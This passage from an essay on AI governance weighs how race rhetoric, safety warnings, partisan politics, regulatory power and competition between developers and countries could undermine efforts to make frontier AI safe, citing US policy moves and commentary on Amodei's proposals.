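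Race talk has also reached American AI policy. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission created by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A presidential order the following year compared the urgency of the AI race to that of the Manhattan Project. Officials adopted the language, but they may have acted the same way without it. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han doesn't show whether such talk changes behaviour either, because its players responded only to what their rivals did.

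Warnings about the dangers of AI can attract people and money to building it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman had reason to provoke a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that MIRI ran.

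**Safety can become a partisan cause.** In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. After Amodei's September essay, Trump spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, and Vice President JD Vance called companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse, according to *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece on the progressive site Common Dreams.

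Exaggeration may make this worse. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei thinks warnings about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in language resembling religion or science fiction, before opinion swung towards the opportunities. Quartz reports that he expects careless overregulation to provoke a backlash. He runs a company that such rules would restrain, so he isn't a neutral judge of what is excessive.

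The issue hasn't split neatly along party lines. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both supported the call to prohibit superintelligence, according to Persuasion. Two weeks after his "conspiracy" remark, Trump signed the White House Accord. The risk of a partisan split is greater when safety groups fund candidates, because elected officials may then associate the cause with whichever party benefits.

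**Rules can concentrate power.** Besides protecting established companies, a law could give officials power that they misuse. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but says nothing about how to align the officials who hold a kill switch.

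The US government already has some of this power. In June it used existing export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A safety law could therefore restrain officials if it stated when they may stop a model and how a company can appeal, though a vague law would add to their power.

**Development can move to less careful developers.** Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If only careful companies slow down, customers and investors may move to the others. The same could happen between countries.

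In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and the American share of papers on them then fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004. Some of the work went to Britain, which regulated it strictly, so research that leaves a country doesn't always go somewhere less careful. Frontier AI could be harder to move because it needs huge data centres, but a rival that already has them can take over customers without moving anything.
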